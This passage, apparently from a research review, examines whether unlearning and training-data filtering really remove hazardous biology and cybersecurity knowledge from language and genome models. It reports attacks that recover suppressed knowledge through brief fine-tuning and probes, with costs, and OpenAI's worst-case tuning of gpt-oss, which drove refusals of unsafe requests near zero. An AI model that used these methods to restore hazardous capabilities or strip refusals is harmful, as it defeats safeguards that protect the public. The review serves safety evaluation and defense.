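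This would explain why a few examples are enough. Standard unlearning disturbs what the forget-set texts have in common and leaves the details of each fact largely intact. Training on any few of those texts can repair the common part, and the model can then use the details of all of them. In terms of the linear case, v lies in directions that nearly every relearning example shares.

The best test of this account changes only the unlearning method. Xiao and colleagues compared MCU, which removes the dominant components before computing the loss, with versions that removed the same number of middle components or random directions. After relearning, accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity was 31.6% with the dominant components removed, 36.9% with middle ones and 37.6% with random directions. On biology the gap was only about 3 points. The ordering supports the account, but the differences are small.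 The theory also assumes that training is approximately linear and that the attacker's data has the same dominant components as the forget set.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) shows a similar reversal in Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights. Gradient ascent cut its accuracy on the data it was meant to forget from 78.9% to zero and shifted its activations by 31.66 on the paper's scale. Relearning restored accuracy to 78.2% and reduced the shift to 1.04. Prompts, jailbreaks and 4-bit rounding had recovered nothing from the model, so an auditor who relied on those tests would have missed knowledge that fine-tuning could restore.

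The linear derivation also suggests which edits should last. An example can change a weight only if it activates that weight's input, so an edit to weights that the attacker's data never activates will survive. *Distance Is Not Enough* uses this idea to define a score that is high when unlearning mostly changes weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Across 30 unlearned models, the score's rank correlation with the amount recovered was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved.

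The paper also removes such weights. On Qwen2.5-14B, this cut the WMDP cybersecurity score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retain data left it at 41.7%. Removal also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%. An attacker with forget-set data could reactivate the edited weights.

### Reading the weights of a two-layer network

Researchers can't simply look up where a large model stores a fact. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoid this problem by using networks small enough to read. They trained two-layer networks to recognise whether an input satisfies at least one of several clauses, each of which requires a particular group of variables to be true. Some neurons have visibly large weights on the variables of one clause, so researchers can treat each clause as a piece of knowledge and check the weights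 to see whether it is still there.

Kodama and colleagues erased a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent raised the network's loss on the clause. The task-vector method trained a copy of the network to be better at the clause, then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trained a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on everything except the clause. The researchers then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when it recognised the clause 80% of the time. The distance in the table is 0 if the weights that encode the clauses still point the same way as before and 1 if they are at right angles.

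| Method | Distance from original | Trained on the erased clause | Trained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 epochs | 37 epochs, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 epochs | Never |

After gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the networks no longer responded to the clause, but the weights that encoded it had hardly changed. Training on other clauses often restored the response. The distilled network had a different arrangement of weights and never recovered the clause this way. It didn't reach the threshold even when its training data covered all the clauses, including the erased one.

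The other clauses in this experiment helped recovery even though they used different variables. The training examples also contained extra true variables as noise, some of which could belong to the erased clause, so the inputs overlapped. In the linear case, recovery comes from overlap. When Kodama and colleagues increased the overlap by letting clauses share variables, the proportion of runs that recovered rose from 46% to 83% after gradient ascent and from 83% to 100% after the task-vector method.

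After erasure by the task-vector method, over 90% of the size of the weight change during fine-tuning lay along the line that erasure had followed, which would not have happened if the weights had moved at random. This measure doesn't distinguish moving back along the line from moving further out, but the weights presumably moved back, since the clause returned.

### Agreement and scale

In all three accounts, suppression makes a limited change that further training reverses, and most of what encodes the knowledge stays in place. The change is in a few neurons in one account, in the main directions of the activations in another, and in a slight shift spread over all the weights in the third. These accounts are compatible, since altering a few neurons could also shift the activations along a few directions.

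These explanations are not equally well tested. Kodama and colleagues read the knowledge directly in a two-layer model, but leave larger models to future work. Jain and colleagues used small transformers and simple tasks. Xiao and colleagues tested their method on models with 8 or 9 billion weights, large enough to answer WMDP questions, but they use the movement of activations to infer where the details of each fact are stored. None of the three groups studied a model near the size of today's strongest models.

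Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that the length of training also matters. They trained small transformers on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude longer.

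The learning rate η affected the two stages differently. In t steps, a steady push moves a weight by about ηt, while random pushes move it by about η√t, so the time needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random ones. The time until the ability was suppressed scaled as 1/η and the time until it was lost scaled as 1/η², which suggests that accumulated noise caused the loss. Weight decay could make the model lose the ability sooner without changing how quickly suppression set in. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, but saw the two stages there only "in limited cases".

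### Why the same change can blind a probe

Even if unlearning changes little, a probe trained on the activations can fail, partly because of where the change happens. A probe of a layer before the change still works, as with the image classifiers whose last layer had shifted away from a forgotten class, but a probe of a later layer receives the same disturbed activations that the model uses to produce its output.

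The rest of the answer concerns noise. Suppose the later layers of a model receive a yes-or-no answer as a signal of 2 or −2, multiplied by a gate s that is the same for every question on a topic. Other information in the activations adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1:

h = s × (±2) + noise

With the gate fully open, at s = 1, the sign of h gives the right answer 98% of the time. If unlearning reduces s to 0.02, the signal shrinks to 0.04 and the sign is right only 51.6% of the time. The model's output is then close to guessing, and so is any probe of h. Multiplying h by 50 doesn't help the probe, because it multiplies the noise as well. On a test half as long as WMDP's biology part, the 1.6-point advantage over guessing would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

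Fine-tuning can open the gate before the noise is added. If the later layers still read the signal as before, training on any question pushes s upwards, whether the answer is yes or no. Training on a few questions can therefore restore the answers to all the others. Fine-tuning only has to correct one number shared by all the questions, while the probe has to find a faint trace of each answer in fixed activations.

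Real unlearning is more complicated than a single gate, but RMU behaves somewhat like one. Blocking two directions in the activations undid most of its effect on biology.

A failed probe can also reflect real loss. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, probe accuracy fell only when they used a higher learning rate on a model that had rarely counted b before. Relearning to count a then took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had originally learned to count b instead. This advantage was much smaller than when probes succeeded. Luo and colleagues saw a similar change in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped producing French long before step 100, and at that stage it could relearn French immediately. Later its activations stopped distinguishing coherent French from shuffled words, and relearning became much harder. A failed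 probe is therefore weaker evidence of loss after a short unlearning run than after very long training on other material.

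## Comparison with models that never had the knowledge

Probing, erasure and fine-tuning all search a model whose contents are in doubt. A never-exposed model doesn't need searching, because its developer knows what went into it. If the training text contained no information about an answer Y, the weights can't contain any either:

I(θ, Y) = 0

Deeb and Roger use the same condition to define removal. An unlearned model has to be tested for it, but a model that was never exposed to the knowledge meets it because of how it was made. A never-exposed model is therefore the best available standard of true absence.

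The drawback is that this comparison requires a second full training run, and another for each further body of knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, consider a developer who wants five versions of a model, one with no specialist knowledge and four with one specialism each. Training them separately on filtered data takes five times the computing of training one. Most researchers who build never-exposed models therefore keep them small and use harmless material, such as a language, in place of hazardous knowledge.

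### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues used never-exposed models to test an ideal form of unlearning. They trained a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and trained a second model of the same design on English alone. Korean was the knowledge to be lost. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

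Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the probability that the English-only model gives to x as the next token, and q(x) is the probability that the copying model gives it. The sum is zero only if the two models agree about every possible token. As a control, a third model learned to copy the same outputs from random starting weights. By the end of training, the divergence was close to zero for both copies.

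The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The model that had once known Korean learned it quickly and was the fastest at every learning rate. The copy that had started from random weights learned it slowly, at about the same pace as the English-only model.

An arithmetic version gave the same result. The models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The original model trained for 1,000 steps on a mixture of English text, equations and word problems. For the never-exposed model, Lee and colleagues replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English text.

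Both copies had learned to produce the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must have come from their starting weights. A test that only compared outputs on this kind of text could hardly have shown whether a copy's knowledge of Korean was hidden or absent. Many unlearning methods change a model's outputs, but a real developer has no perfect set of outputs to aim for. This experiment had one, and the match was almost exact, yet the training hid the knowledge without removing it.

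The experiment may exaggerate how much remains in more realistic cases. Korean made up half of the training text, whereas hazardous biology is a small part of a real model's training text, and a fact that appeared only a few times might leave less behind than a whole language.

### Distilling into new weights

One possible remedy for knowledge that survives unlearning is distillation, which means training one model to copy another's outputs. Developers often do this, usually to get a smaller and cheaper model. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods first, then distilled each unlearned model into a new one with random starting weights. The new models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been exposed to the knowledge.

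A new model can learn about an answer only from the teacher's outputs or from the text used for distillation. Knowledge can pass through the outputs only if it still affects them, so the quality of the first unlearning step matters. In the arithmetic experiment, the model left by RMU solved 62% of the problems it was meant to retain and 6.8% of those it was meant to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for maximum entropy. Distillation after RMU also gave less protection than distillation after maximum entropy.

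Distilling from random weights costs about as much as training a new model, so the researchers developed a compromise called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the model by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is a set of random weights like those at the start of a new training run, α controls how much of the old weights is lost, and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. With both at 1, random weights fully replace the old ones. Distillation continues until the damaged model regains 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the retained material, or has trained on the full text once.

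More damage made the models more resistant to relearning, but they also took longer to repair. The relationship was roughly linear for Korean, but for arithmetic, resistance didn't improve much until α reached 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

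The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, shrinking the weights by a quarter and adding no noise. Relearning slowed in every configuration, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers suspect they did too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data, compared with 20% to 35% in the smaller experiments.

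### Whether removal can be cheap

One of the researchers drew a more pessimistic conclusion in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The essay argues that training produces weights that are useful for predicting text, and that each weight supports many abilities at once, so capabilities are not stored in separate pieces. Removing a capability means rebuilding whatever supported it, and the effort required depends on how much has to change. On this view, the search for a robust unlearning method that takes little compute may be misguided, and the approaches that work are never teaching the model the knowledge or damaging the model badly enough to destroy that knowledge.

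The essay says that robust removal requires sufficient damage but that such damage doesn't guarantee it, so a developer would still have to run relearning tests. It offers no formal argument that removal without such damage must fail, and it says suppression may be enough against weaker threats.

The claim is also open to doubt. The failure of many existing methods is limited evidence about methods nobody has tried. UNDO damages all of a model's weights equally, and targeting the weights that matter most for the unwanted capability might leave damage that takes much less compute to repair. The essay's main experiment also removes half of what a model learned, which is probably the case that requires the most compute. Xiao and colleagues' combined method could be a counterexample, although their attack may have missed hidden facts and they had no comparison model that had never been exposed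 to those facts.

### Training without hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues built models of a more realistic size that were never exposed to the knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material. One model was trained on all of the data, and the others were trained on filtered versions.

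The filter has two stages. For the first, a language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Training documents that contained at least two of these terms went on to the second stage, where a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, sorted them into those to keep and those to remove. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

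The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the first stage flagged, which was 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the later material. A weaker version filtered the general text the same way but used both stages on the later material, dropping 4.96% of it. The filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text twice to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

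The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology. On the version of WMDP that scores each answer separately, they performed at chance. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the biology forget set for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, in four runs. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

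The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and the researchers say the attack was not very large. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. The researchers expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. In the learning-rate sweep by Rosati and colleagues, one filtered model scored above 60% on WMDP biology. A model that never had the knowledge can still be taught it, so its resistance measures how much teaching an attacker has to do.

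Another experiment shows why a relearning test needs a model that never had the knowledge as its baseline. The researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information, hoping that training on them would make the true facts harder to learn. The false documents gave no clear extra protection, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores. False text should not teach correct answers, so the models had probably become better at using clues in the questions.

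### Putting the facts in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of the weights, but a user can put them in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstract, even when it contained the answer, so the two defences complement each other. But no model resisted fine-tuning combined with the abstract in the prompt.

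How dangerous it is to give such a model a relevant paper depends on what the model adds. The researchers point out that someone who can find a paper for the model can also read it. However, a reader without training in biology might need the model to explain the paper or combine it with others. A never-exposed model is therefore a good reference for missing facts, but matching it doesn't show that a model is safe, because the never-exposed model may still be able to reason with those facts if someone supplies them.

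Filtering may also be less effective at preventing propensities than at preventing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training text, while a tendency such as toxicity does not depend on particular facts.

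### Keeping knowledge in removable parts

Some researchers try to get a model with the knowledge and a model without it from the same training run. One technique, gradient routing, controls which weights each piece of text can change, so that hazardous knowledge collects in a part of the model that the developer can later delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted knowledge, and training then treats text in three ways:

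- Text labelled as hazardous can change only the reserved weights.
- For some of the text labelled as safe, training switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All other text can change any weight.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

They tested the method on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the articles.

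| Model | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model relearned as slowly as the more strictly filtered one, and seven times more slowly than the RMU model. Some of the delay may reflect general weakness, because masking reduced performance by about as much as cutting training compute by 5%. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model behaved like the one whose training data excluded only biology.

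Masking also works better than filtering when labels are missing. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, equivalent to 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Filtering would have missed all 144 million tokens, and the model would have trained on them normally. Masking probably does better because, once labelled text has made the reserved weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those weights too.

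Roland and colleagues add a separate module to every layer for each specialist subject, and any combination of modules can be removed. They tested a model with 800 million weights, using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the subjects. Removing modules from this one model gave results close to those of five separately filtered models. They measured performance as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the text equally well. With only half of the training text labelled, performance on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, so their method left less knowledge of those subjects in the model.

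Roland and colleagues tested relearning with about half a million tokens, 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect more data to bring back part of the knowledge even in filtered models. The separation in their model was also incomplete by design, because half of the specialist training batches could change the shared weights as well.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

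Both of these methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method meant to move hazardous knowledge out of the main weights of an existing model. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. In further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts, while the model processes ordinary text without them. The router also learns to send hazardous tokens to the new experts. The developer then removes these experts and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model. Before fine-tuning the model for release, the developer puts the new experts back so that they absorb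 whatever the fine-tuning teaches about hazardous topics, and removes them again afterward.

The table shows WMDP biology scores before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which the researchers had removed life-science material. The last column comes from a control experiment in which they kept the new experts out of the model during fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | RMU | REX, experts put back | REX, experts left out |
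|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 83.2% | 44.1% → 78.3% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 32.4% → 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.9% | 29.2% → 60.8% | 33.6% → 41.3% | 33.6% → 55.7% |

REX held up better than RMU on all three models, although on Intern-S2 the score still rose to 55.0%. The last column is more relevant to published weights, because a customer who fine-tunes the public model doesn't have the missing experts. In that case the scores rose to between 56% and 65%, well above the 46% from always choosing the longest answer. Since the fine-tuning data contained no life sciences, most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights that the developer meant to publish.

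Before the RMU step, removing the new experts had left Qwen3.5 at 62.9% and Intern-S2 at 64.3%. Fine-tuning later returned both models to almost exactly those scores, which suggests that it undid the RMU step but did not restore the knowledge removed with the experts. If so, REX removed some of the knowledge and hid the rest. Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune on hazardous text or compare their models with models never exposed to the knowledge, so the result doesn't show how much an attacker could recover.

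### When the reference knows too much

Outside small experiments with clean labels, a never-exposed model's value as a comparison depends on how accurately its training data was filtered. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier misses about one in fifty hazardous documents. More than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

Otherwise harmless documents can also contain hazardous passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. They therefore filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tested both methods with medicine as the knowledge to exclude. For models with 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computing to predict medical text as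 well as the document-filtered model, and more than 7,000 times less to predict it as well as the token-filtered model. The document-filtered model was also meant to lack medical knowledge, but it learned far more than the token-filtered one.

Unlearning looks more effective than it is if the reference model has learned some of the knowledge it was meant to lack. Suppose that after the same fine-tuning, the original model scores 64%, the unlearned model 50%, and a model that never had the knowledge 30%. The corrected recovery is then (50 − 30) / (64 − 30), or 59%. If the data filter misses some relevant material and this raises the reference model's score to 40%, the corrected recovery falls to 42%, although the unlearned model hasn't changed.

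A perfect filter would not solve the problem completely, because a model may infer a missing fact from text the filter rightly keeps. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can infer information that is only implicit in their training data. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could answer whether the coin was biased. Others trained only on input-output pairs could define the function without writing out any reasoning first. These patterns were simple, and inferring a laboratory method from scattered hints would be much harder. But if a model can infer a fact from permitted text, I(θ, Y) is greater than zero even though the fact appears in no document.

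The comparison also depends on which subjects the developer excludes from the reference model's training data. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model trained without biology relearned it slightly faster than the model trained without biology, medicine and chemistry, presumably because medicine and chemistry had taught the first model some biology. Either model could serve as the reference, but if unlearning was meant to preserve medical knowledge, the one trained on medicine is the fairer comparison.

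### From small models to large ones

A developer that can't afford to train a never-exposed model at full size might train a small one and hope that the comparison also holds at full size. Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that its effect increased as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion. Their explanation is that small models improve on specialist text mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can learn just as well from filtered text. Larger models gain more from specialist knowledge, so they lose more when it is missing.

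These results compare filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as their size increased, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. The gap can therefore widen even as the filtered models become more capable.

Leaks may also matter more in large models. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of harmful samples needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous documents, a filter that misses a fixed share of them becomes less adequate as the training data grows. Their masking method leaked less in larger models, but the largest model tested had only 64 million weights.

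The effects of later training are also uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, and they stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules. Comparison with a small model that never had the knowledge can reveal that an unlearning method fails, as it did with Lee and colleagues' English-only model. If a method passes at that size, a developer still has to test the large model.

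## Released models whose developers left hazardous data out

Outsiders checking a released model can rarely retrain it with the missing data included. They have the weights, whatever the developer has published about the data, and their own test results. Their conclusions can affect which models are released. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason for publishing a model's weights.

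### A genome model trained without some viruses

Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data and published the weights. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the exclusion made the model worse at predicting the sequences and properties of human viruses.

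*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested the version with 7 billion weights in three ways.

| Ability | Test data | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting viral sequences | 10.2 million sequences | Perplexity |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | 156,178 mutations from 16 sets of laboratory results | Rank correlation |
| Predicting virulence | 369 laboratory measurements for one type of virus | Correlation |

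Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sequence. A model that guesses evenly among DNA's four letters has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1. The correlations are 0 if predictions have no relation to the laboratory results and 1 if they match perfectly.

### What fine-tuning brought back

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded kinds of virus and tested it on others. When they held out one species but trained on its close relatives, after 50 steps the model predicted the held-out species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. The 50 steps took 0.72 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. When they held out a whole genus, the next larger grouping, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% in one viral family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

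Close relatives share much of their DNA, so training on one species can teach a model about a related one. The quick recovery is therefore poor evidence that Evo 2 already had the knowledge, although it shows that leaving out a single species offers little protection. The results for whole genera suggest that Evo 2 had little hidden knowledge of these sequences.

Fine-tuning also improved predictions of mutation effects. After 2,000 steps, or 28.9 hours of H100 time, the average rank correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers did not exclude these viruses.

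In a separate test, Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of harmful viruses (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025). As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. The table shows the median perplexity of each version.

| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 training genomes | 12 held-out genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
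| Fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model did little better than guessing among four letters. Training on harmful viruses helped a lot with those genomes but only slightly with new ones, where the fine-tuned model's advantage over the control was not statistically significant. On a harder task, predicting properties of a virus that none of the versions had trained on, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The original and the control were at chance, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. Black and colleagues had shortened the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once from a million letters to 4,096, which may have weakened all three versions.

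GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites both studies as evidence that data exclusion slows or deters attackers rather than blocking them.

### What a probe found in the untouched model

Wei and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of the released version of Evo 2. They fitted the mutation-effect probes to 5,600 labelled mutations and tested them on 148,505 others. The correlation was 0.159 or 0.151, depending on how they chose the layer. The model's outputs had scored close to zero, so testing only the outputs would have suggested that the ability was missing.

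For virulence, the probes were trained on only 37 examples, and the probe on the best layer reached a correlation of 0.46 on the remaining 332. Fine-tuning the model on tens of thousands of sequences from the same type of virus sharply lowered perplexity but raised the correlation by only 5%. A developer who used perplexity to check that an exclusion had worked would therefore have learned little about what a probe could predict.

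The mutation result is consistent with hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning raised the score of the model's outputs to about the level that probes had reached before fine-tuning, while the probes' score hardly changed. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to use information in its predictions that its activations already carried.

Some of the probes' success may have come from their labels, so Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a Llama language model that had not trained on DNA sequences. The Evo 2 probes scored 52.8% higher on mutations and 77% higher on virulence, which implies scores of about 0.10 and 0.26 for Llama. Llama therefore reached more than half of each Evo 2 score, and only the difference is evidence of what Evo 2 had learned.

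Wei and colleagues describe the probe results as comparable to those of a model trained without filtering. That comparison covers only mutation effects, since they did not test an unfiltered model on virulence. It was also uneven, because they scored ESM 2 by its own outputs, without a probe or labelled mutations. A probe might have found more in ESM 2 as well.

Even with these reservations, the probe found a signal that would not be expected from Evo 2's training record. The model may have learned it from the DNA its developers did include, because many of the rules that determine whether a mutation damages a protein apply to all organisms. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly notes that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

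The signal was also weak. Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe a correlation of about 0.2 as "far too low for reliable malicious use" in their summary for general readers, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. A probe can show that some ability remains after data exclusion without showing that the ability is dangerous.

### Protein models with an unfiltered twin

The best comparison for Evo 2 would be a second Evo 2, trained the same way but with viruses included. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, built such pairs for protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They used the ESM 2 design and trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the data.

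Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral protein sequences and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The gap between each filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart grew with model size, as it did in language models. The filtered models were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only at the two largest sizes. The average drop in performance at 3 billion weights was 0.124, and most of it came from one viral family.

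Maiwald and colleagues also used probes to test whether a model's activations reveal which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. With a slightly narrower filter, which removed the viral proteins but kept their non-viral relatives, the probes' precision on viral proteins fell by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in the three largest models. The models evidently learned most of this ability from other proteins. A researcher who had only the filtered model might have taken the probe's success as a sign that the filter had let some viral proteins through.

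Comparing a filtered model with its unfiltered twin also changes how to interpret a recovered capability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest models to predict mutation effects, using laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. The table shows the average correlation on viral proteins, with the unfiltered model's scores calculated from the gaps they report.

| Model | Before | After |
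|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.141 | 0.214 |
| Unfiltered | about 0.26 | about 0.31 |

After further training, the filtered model closed 63% of the gap to its unfiltered twin's starting score. The twin also improved with the same training, and the gap between them shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09, so much of the filtered model's gain came from learning the task. Without the twin for comparison, the gain would have looked like the recovery of most of a lost ability.

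Training on the excluded proteins themselves was much more effective. It brought filtered models of every size up to the level of their twins on average, and the computing cost only $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single attack on the 6.9-billion-weight language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text would cost about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data. These attacks supply the missing information, so their low cost doesn't show that it was already hidden in the models.

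The experiment is limited because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and because ESM 2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins even without a filter. This second limit also makes ESM 2 easier for Evo 2's probes to match.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material, especially in biology, out of the training text and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could.

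They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a large computing budget, such as seven figures in dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. One stage rewarded compliance with unsafe requests and brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. Further training aimed to improve the model's skill in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it worked on practice challenges.

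OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored below o3 on all the cybersecurity tests where either model made progress. In simulated networks, every model failed completely without hints.

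Among open models, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology. It scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on the SecureBio tests when both models could browse the web. But OpenAI had not fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 or the other open models, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore underestimate what those models could do. Fine-tuning them too would make the added risk from gpt-oss look smaller, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release did not substantially advance what open models could do.

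These results estimate a ceiling on capability but don't show where the capability came from. The fine-tuning data included biology questions, some from WMDP, and the browser let the model look up facts it lacked. An improvement could therefore come from fewer refusals, new knowledge, better use of old knowledge or a successful search. A developer deciding whether to release a model may not need to distinguish these causes, but someone asking whether filtering had removed the knowledge needs to.

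Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which performed about as well on general tests. OpenAI had not reduced o4-mini's biology data in the same way. After training o4-mini to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss was "not off trend" in biology, so halving gpt-oss's biology data had made no substantial difference.

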